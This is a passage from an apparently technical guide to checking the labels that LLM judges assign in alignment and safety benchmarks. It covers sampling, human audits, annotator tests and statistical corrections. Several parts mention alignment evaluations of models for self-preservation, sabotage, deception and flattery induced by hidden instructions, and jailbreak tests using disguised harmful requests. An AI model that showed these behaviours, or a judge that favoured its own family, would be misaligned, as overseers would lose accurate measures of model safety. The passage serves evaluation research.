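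Seeing a model's suggested labels can influence experts too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one document unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. With suggestions, average agreement with GPT-4 rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.72 (reported as 43.9% and 71.5%), and the experts worked more than twice as fast. The study was small, with four experts and four documents, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every document.

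Both studies used tasks with room for interpretation, whereas *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used one with clear answers, finding carbon dioxide emissions in tables from company reports. The researchers randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of the task, all with suggestions supposedly from an AI. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An audit form should therefore take equal effort whichever answer a person gives, so if people have to write a justification for disagreeing with L, they should also have to write one for agreeing.

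*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly in the blind round and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. But the annotators had already seen how the model labelled 40 fragments before the blind round, and they had no written definitions to work from. With only two annotators, the test is also too small to weigh against the larger experiments.

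"Human-verified" may mean only that somebody saw each of a benchmark's labels and did not object. Such a review catches obvious faults, but it does not show that people would have chosen the same labels themselves. In *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, a person saw the judge's verdicts and was asked to agree or disagree. Agreement on the two most important verdicts was between 87.9% and 93.9%, but it might have been lower if the person had not seen the verdicts first. It helps to check how many people labelled each item, what they could see, and whether the builders corrected, deleted or kept the labels that people rejected.

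### Drawing the sample

A random sample gives the simplest estimate of the overall error rate. If people agree with L's labels on 93 of 100 randomly chosen items, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is roughly 86% to 97%. If the people are right, the label error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 14%. In the earlier example, the order of P and Q flipped once about 7.9% of the labels were wrong, and a sample of 100 can't show whether the benchmark's error rate is above or below that level.

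Greater precision is expensive. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which describes a method for labelling historical English texts, suggests aiming for a margin of error of one percentage point. The required number of items is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the expected accuracy. For an accuracy of 96%, this gives about 1,475 items, or about 600 if the whole benchmark has only 1,000.

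Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare violations. In the running example, the builder could instead have people label all 50 transcripts that L flagged and a random 250 of the 950 it passed. Each of those 250 would then represent 3.8 transcripts (950 / 250), so the builder would have to weight it by 3.8 when estimating totals.

| | Transcripts | Labelled by people | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
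|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L flagged | 50 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| L passed | 950 | 250 | 7 | 3.8 | 27 |

L caught 25 of an estimated 52 violations, so its recall is about 48%. Without the weights, its recall would appear to be 78% (25 of 32). The same correction applies to *The Personalization Mirage*, which sampled 100 claims for each of the judge's four verdicts from a total of about 143,600. An unweighted average over the 400 claims would be accurate for the full set only if the four verdicts were equally common.

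The 48% is uncertain because it depends on only seven missed violations. Allowing for chance, L's recall could be from about 32% to 66%. A second judge from another model family can help by flagging transcripts where L may be wrong. Suppose it flags 60 of the 950 transcripts that L passed, and people confirm 20 of those as violations. If people then use the remaining 190 labels on a random sample of the other 890 transcripts and find one more violation, the range for L's recall narrows to about 35% to 54%. The builder still needs to sample those 890 transcripts because judges from different families often miss the same violations.

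Comparing families takes more labels than estimating one overall rate. To compare L's recall on its relatives with its recall on other models to within 20 percentage points, the builder needs about 48 violations from each group. Since 5% of transcripts contain violations, a random sample would need around 960 transcripts per group, more than either group has. The builder can draw more heavily from transcripts that at least one judge flagged, or add scenarios that provoke more violations. Either way, the sample should include enough transcripts from every evaluated model, and the builder has to calculate the weights separately for each model if the sampling rates differ.

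*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) offers a way to spend a labelling budget more efficiently. The judge scores every item in the first stage, and people rate some of the items in the second. The method calculates how many judge scores and human ratings a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and assigns more human ratings to the kinds of item on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Auditors can also use this design to correct the benchmark's scores.

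*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models as stand-ins for people to choose which items humans will label. The method draws 20 random subsets, measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models on each, and gives people the subset whose level of agreement is closest to that of the full set. Across 15 datasets, it reduced the average error in estimates of the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% compared with random sampling, and needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy.

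Unell and colleagues achieve this saving by giving up the guarantee that their estimate is right on average. Their method also targets one overall measure of agreement, so it doesn't show whether the judge treats models from its own family differently. A benchmark builder worried about label circularity is better off with random draws within each group of evaluated models.

### Bloom's two checks

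Bloom, the Anthropic tool that Petrova and Burden used to draft some of their scenarios, shows how a developer validated an alignment judge. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a model writes scenarios designed to bring out a given behaviour, plays them out with the evaluated model, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. They used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage. A model's result is the share of its transcripts that score 7 or more. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played them out and scored all the transcripts, including those from other Claude models.

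For the first check, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (the appendix gives 12). Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.74 to 0.93 and 0.56 to 0.87.

Gupta and colleagues picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which usually produces a higher correlation than a random sample in which most transcripts are similar. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to show whether the judge is reliable on any one behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the judge's prompts by studying those models' failures. They labelled the 40 transcripts only after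 finalising the prompts, so 0.86 is still a reasonable estimate of the correlation for Opus with those prompts, but the comparison between models is weaker evidence that Claude models are better judges than the others.

Agreement was best at the top and bottom of the scale, which is useful because the published results depend on a cutoff of 7. But the researchers report one correlation for all the transcripts together, so a judge that scored every Claude transcript slightly too low could still achieve a high correlation.

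The second check needs no human labels because it uses models whose behaviour is known in advance. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 hidden instructions to show a quirk, such as flattering users or becoming more and more cheerful. They ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the original, without showing the judge the instructions. They did this for ten quirks, and Bloom gave the altered model clearly higher scores for nine of them.

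The exception was self-promotion. The original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. The check needs no human labels, but the researchers had to read the transcripts to find out why it had failed.

This test exposes a judge that cannot recognise a behaviour at all, but it is much less sensitive to the errors that distort rankings. Suppose an altered model misbehaves in 40 of 50 conversations and the original in 5. A judge that catches only 27% of violations, as L does with its relatives, would still flag about 11 conversations from the first and one from the second. Both models in each of Bloom's pairs were Claude models, so a judge that was equally lenient towards all Claude models would pass. To test for family preference, a builder could give the same quirk to models from several families, check that they all show it equally often,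 and compare how often the judge detects it in each.

### Checking every item

People can also review the whole benchmark. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for *ATBench*, which tests whether models can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in 1,000 records of AI agents using tools. An automated pipeline had generated the records and their labels, and a language model had filtered out implausible records. Every record is labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones also have labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

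Five of the researchers shared the checking. Two of them independently checked each record and its labels, and a third settled any disagreement. The records average nearly 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading all 1,000 records twice would take about 400 hours.

The reviewers changed only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but made 165 changes to the more detailed labels. These changes affected 129 records, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. However, the reviewers could see the existing labels, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen. A smaller study in the same paper gives some idea of this. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with the final labels.

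| Label | Changed during the full review | Students' answers that differed from the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 13% | 15% |
| How the agent failed | 13% | 33% |
| Resulting harm | 7% | 15% |

After people had checked every label, independent student labellers still chose a different type of failure from the final label a third of the time. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to categories that are close in meaning, though some of the differences could also be errors that the reviewers missed. The students' agreement with one another would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only their agreement with the final labels.

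The study did not repeat the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so the five corrections show only that reviewers rarely objected to a verdict. The true error rate could be higher than 0.5%. A builder with 400 hours might learn more about the error rate by collecting two blind labels on each of 500 records and leaving the rest unreviewed. A full review is better for correcting the published data, since a sample leaves most of the wrong labels in place.

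### When annotators use language models themselves

An audit is no longer independent if the people doing it ask a chatbot for the answers. Suppose one person labels each of the 1,000 transcripts in the running example, but 30% of the labels come from a model that gives the same verdicts as L. L would appear to be right on all of those, so even though L had not changed, its measured precision and recall would both rise from 50% to about 65%.

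Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to, and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. Later estimates vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions in one laboratory's studies were evidently written with a model's help. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the figure at about 9% of 928 participants on the recruitment platform Prolific. It compared what people typed with what they submitted, which is more direct evidence but cannot distinguish a chatbot from other outside help. The participants it flagged performed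 better than the rest, so discarding poor work would not have removed them.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies seemed to come from a machine, compared with 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test. The study looked for surveys completed entirely by software, not for people who read the question and ask a chatbot for help, so its result does not contradict the 9%.

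Researchers often suspect that crowd workers have used a model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100 researchers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a model. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

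These estimates come from surveys and writing tasks, and the rate for people who only click "deceptive" or "not deceptive" could be higher or lower. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) provides the closest evidence, reporting that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Cox's sources describe using AI as common, but Cox gives no rate. Some contractors on such projects rate ChatGPT's responses, which is similar to labelling for a benchmark. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

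When auditors only click a label, there is no writing style to help show whether they copied a model's answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing annotators with one another after accounting for a model's labels. Among the transcripts that the labeling model L passed, two people who read carefully will tend to flag some of the same ones. Two people who copied L will flag none, and two who clicked at random will agree no more than chance would predict. In either case, their answers share no information beyond L's labels. The method requires labels from the model that people copied, or from one that behaves similarly, and enough violations among the passed transcripts for the pattern to show.

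For a few hundred transcripts, the simplest protection against annotators using chatbots is to hire people the builder knows and pay them for the time they need to read carefully. The builder can also record how long each transcript stays open and ask annotators to highlight the passage that decided their verdict, whichever verdict they give. Neither measure proves that a person did the reading, since a chatbot can also find a passage. Ordinary attention checks are even weaker because a model will usually pass them. AI-detection software is not a good substitute. The instructions Cox obtained tell OpenAI's reviewers not to use it because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead.

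## Judging whether the labels are good enough

Once people have independently labelled a sample, the builder can decide whether the labelling model's verdicts are good enough to rank models. The level of agreement needed depends on how often people agree with each other. A labelling model that agrees with people 90% of the time is doing well if two people agree 88% of the time, but badly if they agree 99% of the time.

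### Comparing the judge with a second person

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to harmful requests when part of the request is in another language. Two model judges assessed whether the model refused in each response and whether it supplied useful harmful content ("unsafe compliance"). Two people then labelled 185 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts or the names of the evaluated models. The researchers settled the five labels on which the two disagreed or were unsure.

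| | Refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 183 of 185 (kappa 0.946) | 182 of 183 (kappa 0.963) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the final human labels | 182 of 185 (kappa 0.921) | 178 of 185 (kappa 0.780) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash with the final human labels | 183 of 185 (kappa 0.946) | 177 of 185 (kappa 0.755) |

On refusal, the judges matched the human labels about as closely as the two people matched each other. On unsafe compliance, the two people agreed almost perfectly and the judges matched them less well, so an unclear rubric probably doesn't explain the judges' mistakes. Pooling the two verdicts hides this difference and shows only that Claude agreed with people 97% of the time.

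The direction of the errors also matters. Claude flagged six responses as unsafe that people considered safe, and missed one that people considered unsafe. Together with the kappa, these counts imply that people found 15 unsafe responses and Claude flagged 20, 14 of them correctly. Its recall was 93% and its precision 70%, and it overstated the number of unsafe responses by a third. Seven errors are too few to show that Claude tends to over-flag, because if both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. Qwen's errors were also mostly over-flagging, by seven to one, but the two judges may be making the same mistakes, so this may not be independent evidence.

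With only six or seven false flags spread over four evaluated models, this audit can't show whether the judges over-flag some models more than others.

The labels may be unreliable for one of the four models, GPT-5.4 mini, which almost always refused. The two judges gave its responses the same verdict on unsafe compliance 99.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.08. One judge flagged 5 of 2,691 responses and the other flagged 19, but they both flagged only one response. For the other three models, kappa was 0.88 to 0.92. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise against ranking GPT-5.4 mini's unsafe rate against the others'.

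### A weak spot behind a 93% average

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small models on harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms, such as text with emoji or unusual spellings. The labels separate harmful compliance, safe responses, failures to understand the request, and unclassifiable responses. A simple rule labelled short refusals, and a model judge, Nemotron 3 Ultra, labelled nearly everything else.

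One person labelled 100 randomly chosen responses without seeing the automated labels and agreed with 93 of them. The same person labelled 25 responses chosen because they were hard: the request was heavily disguised, and the judge had called the response either safe or a failure to understand. The person agreed with 15 of those labels (60%). With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, which is still well below 93%.

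Errors in the "failure to understand" label affect some models' scores much more than others. Across both samples, the annotator checked 29 of these labels on heavily disguised requests and changed 6 to "safe response". If the same share of all such labels is wrong, Mistral 7B's safe-response rate is about 8 percentage points too low, because 40% of its responses carry that label. Only 3% of Gemma 2 9B's responses do, so its error is well under one point. The gaps between the five models are wide enough that this correction would not change their order, but it could easily reorder models with closer scores.

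Neither the judge's confidence nor a second judge gave a good estimate of how often the labels were wrong. Nemotron reported high confidence on every response in the audit, including the ones it seems to have mislabeled. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, agreed with 90% of the "failure to understand" labels it checked, while the human annotator agreed with only 19 of 29 (66%) on heavily disguised requests. The second judge still helped identify the kind of error, because in all five cases where it disagreed with that label, it judged the response safe, which was also the annotator's most common correction.

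With only one annotator, we can't tell whether a second person would also have disagreed with the first on ten of those 25 responses. If so, the categories need clearer definitions, and a better judge would not help much.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A builder who has two annotators can still make the mistake of comparing the judge's accuracy with the rate at which the annotators agree with each other. Suppose two people each get 90% of yes/no verdicts right and make their mistakes independently. They agree on only 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that matches the correct labels 85% of the time exceeds that agreement rate but is less accurate than either person. A fair comparison measures the judge and a person against the same third party.

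Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. The builder leaves one person out and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. The model beats that person if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
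4. The builder repeats this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is there because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of allowance can change the result. Suppose the model and the left-out person tie on 80 of 100 transcripts, the model does better on 8 and the person does better on 12. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 88% and the person's is 92%. The model wins easily with an allowance of 0.2, but does not win with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09).

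On nine of the ten datasets in the original experiments, at least one of six models passed the test. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier agreed with experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another. A model can fail because there are too few labels, even if it is no worse than people, and only about two experts had labelled each MT-Bench item. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, so a benchmark with several kinds of label needs a separate test for each.

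The basic test has a serious weakness for alignment benchmarks, where violations are often rare. Suppose three people label 100 transcripts from the running example and agree on every one. L disagrees with them on about five, so it ties on 95 and loses on 5, which is enough to pass even with the strictest of the three suggested allowances. A labeller that never flags anything would also pass. Similarly, when people rated a set of summaries for consistency, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed because it gave that score about as often, although its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with theirs. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight to prevent this.

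A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by correcting for chance. It starts with three human labels per item and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label, calculates alpha again, and repeats the process on many random resamples of the data. By default, the model passes if it raises disagreement by no more than a tenth, after allowing for chance variation. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04 to 0.56. In the running example, where the three people are unanimous, replacing one of them with L would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.65, and replacing one with the labeller that never flags anything would cut it to about 0.48, so both fail.

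This version also works when different people label different items, as is common with crowd workers. Omar and colleagues tried it with 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations passed. They could check the results on one set of photographs with known correct labels. There, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

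The test is unreliable if people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. This minimum is still far too low to support fine distinctions between evaluated models.

Passing either test justifies using the model in place of one more annotator, for that task and with that prompt. It does not prove that the labels are right, because people may share the model's mistakes, or that the ranking is fair, because neither test accounts for which evaluated model wrote each response. If people disagreed with one another about as often as L disagrees with them, L could pass *AltRA-Test* even though its errors put A and B in the top two places.

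### When a model chooses which labels people check

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four automated safety judges did little better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The researchers used five methods, from simple requests to automated attacks, to try to get harmful content out of four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, the paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

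Those figures measure the judges' accuracy only on responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, because people rated no others. The researchers filtered the responses this way to save money, since most attacks fail and most of the resulting refusals are easy to label. But the filter removed nearly all the easy cases, along with every harmful response that the fifth judge had missed.

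In the running example, L's accuracy is 95% on all 1,000 transcripts but only 50% on the 50 it flags. Another judge with the same blind spots would have the same two accuracies.

The study does answer the narrower but important question of whether other judges can tell if one judge is right when it reports that an attack has succeeded. These four mostly could not. Combining their votes did not solve the problem, because on several kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. All four are specialised safety classifiers published in 2024, so the result is weaker evidence about the large general-purpose models that many benchmarks now use as judges.

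The paper's numbers also conflict. It gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442, and describes the labels as 1,437 harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). Since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, the percentages were probably swapped, which also fits the statement that harmless ratings were the most common. The fifth judge was wrong about 78% of the responses it flagged if the counts are right, but 22% if the percentages are right. The balanced subset is half harmful and half harmless either way, so the conflict doesn't affect the coin-flip result.

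One proposed remedy is to keep only the 41 kinds of request, out of 100, that the judges handle best. This raises average accuracy to 70% but changes what the benchmark covers. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, dropping the hard cases will leave less propaganda in the benchmark, and a model that is bad at refusing to write it will look safer.

Benchmark builders often correct an answer key by running a model on the benchmark, asking people to check the items where the model disagrees with the key, and changing the labels that turn out to be wrong. This improves the key but favours the model used to choose which items to check.

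In the earlier answer key, 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. P disagrees with 60 of the wrong labels and copies the other 40. If people review only the questions on which P disagrees with the key, they will fix the 60 and never look at the 40.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| Score with the original key | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Score after people check P's disagreements | 91.0% | 82.8% |

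The table assumes that Q copies three quarters of the wrong labels in both groups. The label error rate falls from 10% to 4% and the right model now ranks first, so the correction is worth making. But P shares every remaining error, and its score is now four points too high, compared with two for Q. Against a stronger rival, those extra two points could put P ahead unfairly. The number of labels that people changed is also a poor guide to how many wrong labels are left. Estimating that requires people to check a random sample of the items on which P agreed with the key.

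### When there may be no single right label

Some disagreements between judges don't come from mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judge whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with the company's Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. All three judges received the full document.

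Claude objected to 48% of the 5,000 responses, Gemini to 37% and o3 to 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers, was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the evaluated model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false. Claude objected because leaving out two well-established theories conflicts with the document's emphasis on factual accuracy. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang, and the evaluated model declined. Gemini approved the refusal because the document allows a model to push back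 politely. Claude objected because the document lets users transform their own material.

No judge was consistently the strict one in the cases the researchers examined. They generated the scenarios to force a choice between competing values, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

How a benchmark builder combines the judges' verdicts can matter more than the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five of the OpenAI models they evaluated broke the rules in the same scenario. Among the scenarios where those models' responses differed most, the rate was 9.7% if a majority of judges had to object to a response, and 49.4% if one objection was enough.

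People also differ in how they label, sometimes along social lines. Omar and colleagues applied their test to DICES-350, a set of conversations that people from different backgrounds had rated for safety. Four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Failure in one group could partly reflect its smaller number of ratings, but passing on the pooled ratings doesn't show that a model would pass in every group. Overall agreement among the annotators was only 0.20, so a majority label on this dataset hides a lot of disagreement.

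When more than one verdict is reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. Most audits force raters to pick one, which can make a sound judge look inaccurate. Suppose that either verdict is reasonable on 100 borderline transcripts, and that raters forced to choose label 70% of them "deceptive" while the judge labels 30% that way. If the two sets of labels are independent, they will match on only about 42 transcripts. If raters instead mark both verdicts as reasonable, the judge makes no errors on these transcripts.

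A builder can also report scores as ranges that allow for borderline cases. Suppose model C has 6 clear violations and 5 borderline ones, while model D has 8 clear violations and 1 borderline one. C then has between 6 and 11 violations, and D has 8 or 9. C has fewer violations than D if borderline cases don't count and more if they do, so the benchmark should publish both ranges and treat the models as tied. If most of the borderline cases are of one kind, such as misleading omissions, the builder may be able to settle them by adding a rule to the rubric. This makes the labels more consistent, but the builder is then deciding what the benchmark counts as deception, and readers need to know that.

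### Correct labels on an invalid test

A benchmark can have accurate labels and still measure the wrong thing. In Maddula's results, the five models complied with 22.9% of harmful requests in plain text but only 0.1% of those in encoded text. A benchmark that labelled responses only as "harmful" or "not harmful" would make the models look far safer on encoded requests, even though nearly all its labels would be correct.

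In 65.6% of responses to encoded requests, the models had failed to understand what they were being asked. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain requests. It complied with none of the encoded ones, but it had misunderstood 97% of them. When asked about attacking a database, it once replied with a recipe for tomato sauce. An audit of the "harmful" and "not harmful" labels would never reveal these misunderstandings, because a person would also label the recipe as harmless.

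Irrelevant clues that predict the labels also threaten a benchmark's validity. MSSBench tests whether a model notices when an image makes an ordinary request unsafe. In its chat section, image size alone predicts 82.3% of the labels, so a model could score well by learning which sizes tend to go with unsafe situations. This does not show that any model does so, but it means a high score is not good evidence that a model understood the situation in the image.

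A builder can look for such clues by training a simple classifier on features that should not matter, such as prompt length, image size or the model that wrote the scenario. If the classifier predicts the labels much better than always guessing the most common label, the builder should balance those features across the labels. More human labelling won't help, since the labels may all be right.

### Setting the standard before the audit

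The builder should write down what counts as good enough before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a version of the judge that passes. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, the share of passing combinations rose from 35% to 47% when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods. Some of that gain is real, since some prompts are better than others, but some may be luck. A builder can separate the two by using one set of human labels to choose the prompt and another to run the audit.

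The standard should also depend on what the builder wants to publish.

| Claim | What the audit has to show |
|---|---|
| "Model C deceives in 3% of scenarios" | L finds nearly all of C's violations and makes few false accusations, or the two kinds of error cancel out |
| "C deceives less than D" | L's errors change the two scores by nearly the same amount, or by much less than the gap between them |
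| "B is among the worst models" | L's errors are too small to move B out of the bottom group |
| "L can replace a human annotator" | L passes a replacement test for this label, and people agree well enough for the test to mean something |

Claims about how models rank are the hardest to support. In the running example, each model has 200 transcripts, neighbouring models differ by only two violations, and the best and worst differ by eight. Suppose people label a random 60 transcripts from each model, 300 in all, and L is wrong on about 5% of them. The builder could then estimate the net effect of L's errors on one model's count only to within nine or ten transcripts either way. That margin is larger than the gap between the best and worst models, so the builder could find that L agrees with people about 95% of the time and still not know how the five models rank.

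## Correcting scores with a human-labelled subset

Even an audit too small to settle a ranking can improve the scores. The builder uses human labels on a sample to estimate how much the labelling model's verdicts raise or lower each model's score, then adjusts for it. The corrected score estimates what each model would get with human labels throughout, so it still includes the effect of any mistakes people make.

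### Working back from the labeller's error rates

The earlier formula for verdicts gives the share of transcripts flagged from the true rate of violations, the labeller's recall and its false-flag rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-flag rate. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

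Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flagged rate.

Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags violations in 12% of model M's transcripts and 10% of model N's. M's corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%, and N's is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. But if N belongs to the same model family as the labeller, and the labeller catches only 60% of N's violations, N's corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%, which is higher than M's.

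Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used 10% of the human votes to correct its verdicts. The correction brought the average error in the win rate close to zero for all six models. However, the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to rank models with similar scores.

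### Why each model needs its own error rates

Measuring the error rates once and applying them to every model saves a lot of human labelling, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. The formula then subtracts the same number from every model's flagged rate and divides by the same number, which changes the gaps between models but not their order.

In the running example, L's overall recall is 50% and its false-flag rate is 2.6%. The table shows the results when the builder applies these rates to all five models, and when the builder uses separate rates for L's relatives and the other models.

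| Model | Violations found by people | Flags by L | Corrected with shared rates | Corrected with separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (L's family) | 12 | 3 | −4.8 | 11.1 |
| B (L's family) | 14 | 4 | −2.7 | 14.9 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| D | 8 | 14 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| E | 10 | 16 | 22.7 | 10.4 |

The shared correction leaves A and B in the top two places, more than doubles their lead, and gives them an impossible negative number of violations. Separate rates restore the correct order, but they come from human labels on all 1,000 transcripts. Rates from a small sample would be much less precise.

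The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that flags honest and deceptive transcripts equally often. A shared correction divides every gap by J, which enlarges errors most when the labeller is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much J varies between evaluated models. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, which has known answers.

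| Judge and subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |

In biology, the Gemma judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they came from Gemma 3 than when they came from Qwen. The cause is more likely to be something about Gemma 3's answers than family preference, because Mistral Large had the same difficulty. Separate rates for each family may therefore not be enough, and it is safest to measure them for each evaluated model.

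Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, along with the difference in J between models and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the builder should not use the same error rates for both models. Using the same rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In the mathematics results for Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02. The two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart in the wrong order. Dividing by either model's J would widen that gap to between 9 and 12 points.

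A labeller can have the same J on two models and still bias the comparison between them. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and the reverse on the other. J is 0.6 for both. If each model deceives in 10% of its transcripts, the labeller flags 36% of the first model's transcripts and 16% of the second's. Builders should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity across models, as well as J.

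### Adding the average difference between people and the model

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. It takes the labeller's flagged rate on all responses and adds the average difference between people's labels and the labeller's on the audited ones:

corrected rate = flagged rate + average of (human label − model label)

A label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a labelling model flags 12% of an evaluated model's 5,000 responses, and people audit a random 200 of them.

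| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 12 | 12 |
| Model passes | 6 | 170 |

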